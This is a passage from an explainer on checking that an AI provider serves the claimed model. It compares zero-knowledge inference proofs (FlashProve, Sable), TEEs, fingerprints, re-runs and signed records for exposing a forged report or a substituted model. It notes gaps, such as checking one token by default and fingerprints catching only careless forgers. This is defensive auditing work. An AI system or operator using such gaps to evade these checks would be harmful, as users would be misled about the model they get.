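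The largest model with such a proof by late 2026 is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the proof system, FlashProve, in November. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 proves a batch of 24 requests, each up to 1,024 tokens long, in 221 to 226 seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check, and that proving takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

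Progress has been fast. Early in 2026, Jin and colleagues dismissed such proofs as impractical, saying they could take up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. The advertised speed of about 110 tokens per second therefore measures how much text the prover processes, not how much of a reply it checks. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

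Solberg built a competing system with different strengths:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Proving time | 221–226 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| What the proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply, with sampling and stopping |
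| Size of the proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so Sable is for open ones.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers produced by ordinary serving software, including its floating-point rounding and random sampling, without converting the model to integers. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model several hundred times smaller than Maverick, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time.

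Users of these systems have to trust the hash functions, the mathematics of the proof system and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip vendor. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main properties in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. An error in the checking program is a more serious risk to integrity than an error in the prover, because a false proof from a faulty prover would still have to pass the check.

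The user also needs the right commitment, just as a TEE's user needs the right reference value. Nobody offers the service yet, and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Which combinations expose a forged report

| Method | Extra cost | Can the weights stay secret? | What it can detect | Whom or what the user trusts |
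|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Usually a modest loss of speed | Yes | Changes to anything measured | The chip vendor and whoever houses the machine |
| One-word fingerprint | Cents per audit | Yes | A different model behind most requests | A reference copy of the model |
| Re-running a sample | Often a few hundred requests | Only if the owner or a TEE does it | Differences above the tolerance | Whoever does the re-run |
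| Signed record | A signature per answer | Yes | Changes made after signing | The signer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72–94 times the GPU time (FlashProve) | Yes | A different model, for the tokens checked | The cryptography and the checking program |

For an open model, combining a TEE with random re-runs on the auditor's own machine is probably the best option available now. A forged report doesn't change the substitute model's output, so the re-runs are as likely to expose the substitution as they would be without a TEE. If the tolerance is tight enough, they can also reveal a change that a genuine report missed, such as quantisation during loading. Fingerprints are easy to add but would catch only a careless forger. Signed records add evidence to either method, unless the signing key comes from the forged report.

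If the model is secret, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the re-runs. The provider would sign every answer before the user or an auditor chose which ones it had to prove. A missing proof would count as a failure. If a service handles a million requests a day and each proof takes 72 times the GPU time of a normal request, 299 proofs would take as much GPU time as about 21,500 requests, or roughly 2% of the daily load. Proving every answer would take 72 times the GPU time of the normal load. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit and its default of checking one token would still leave gaps in the checking.

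None of these methods protects the prompts, which a provider with a stolen attestation key can read even while it runs the right model.
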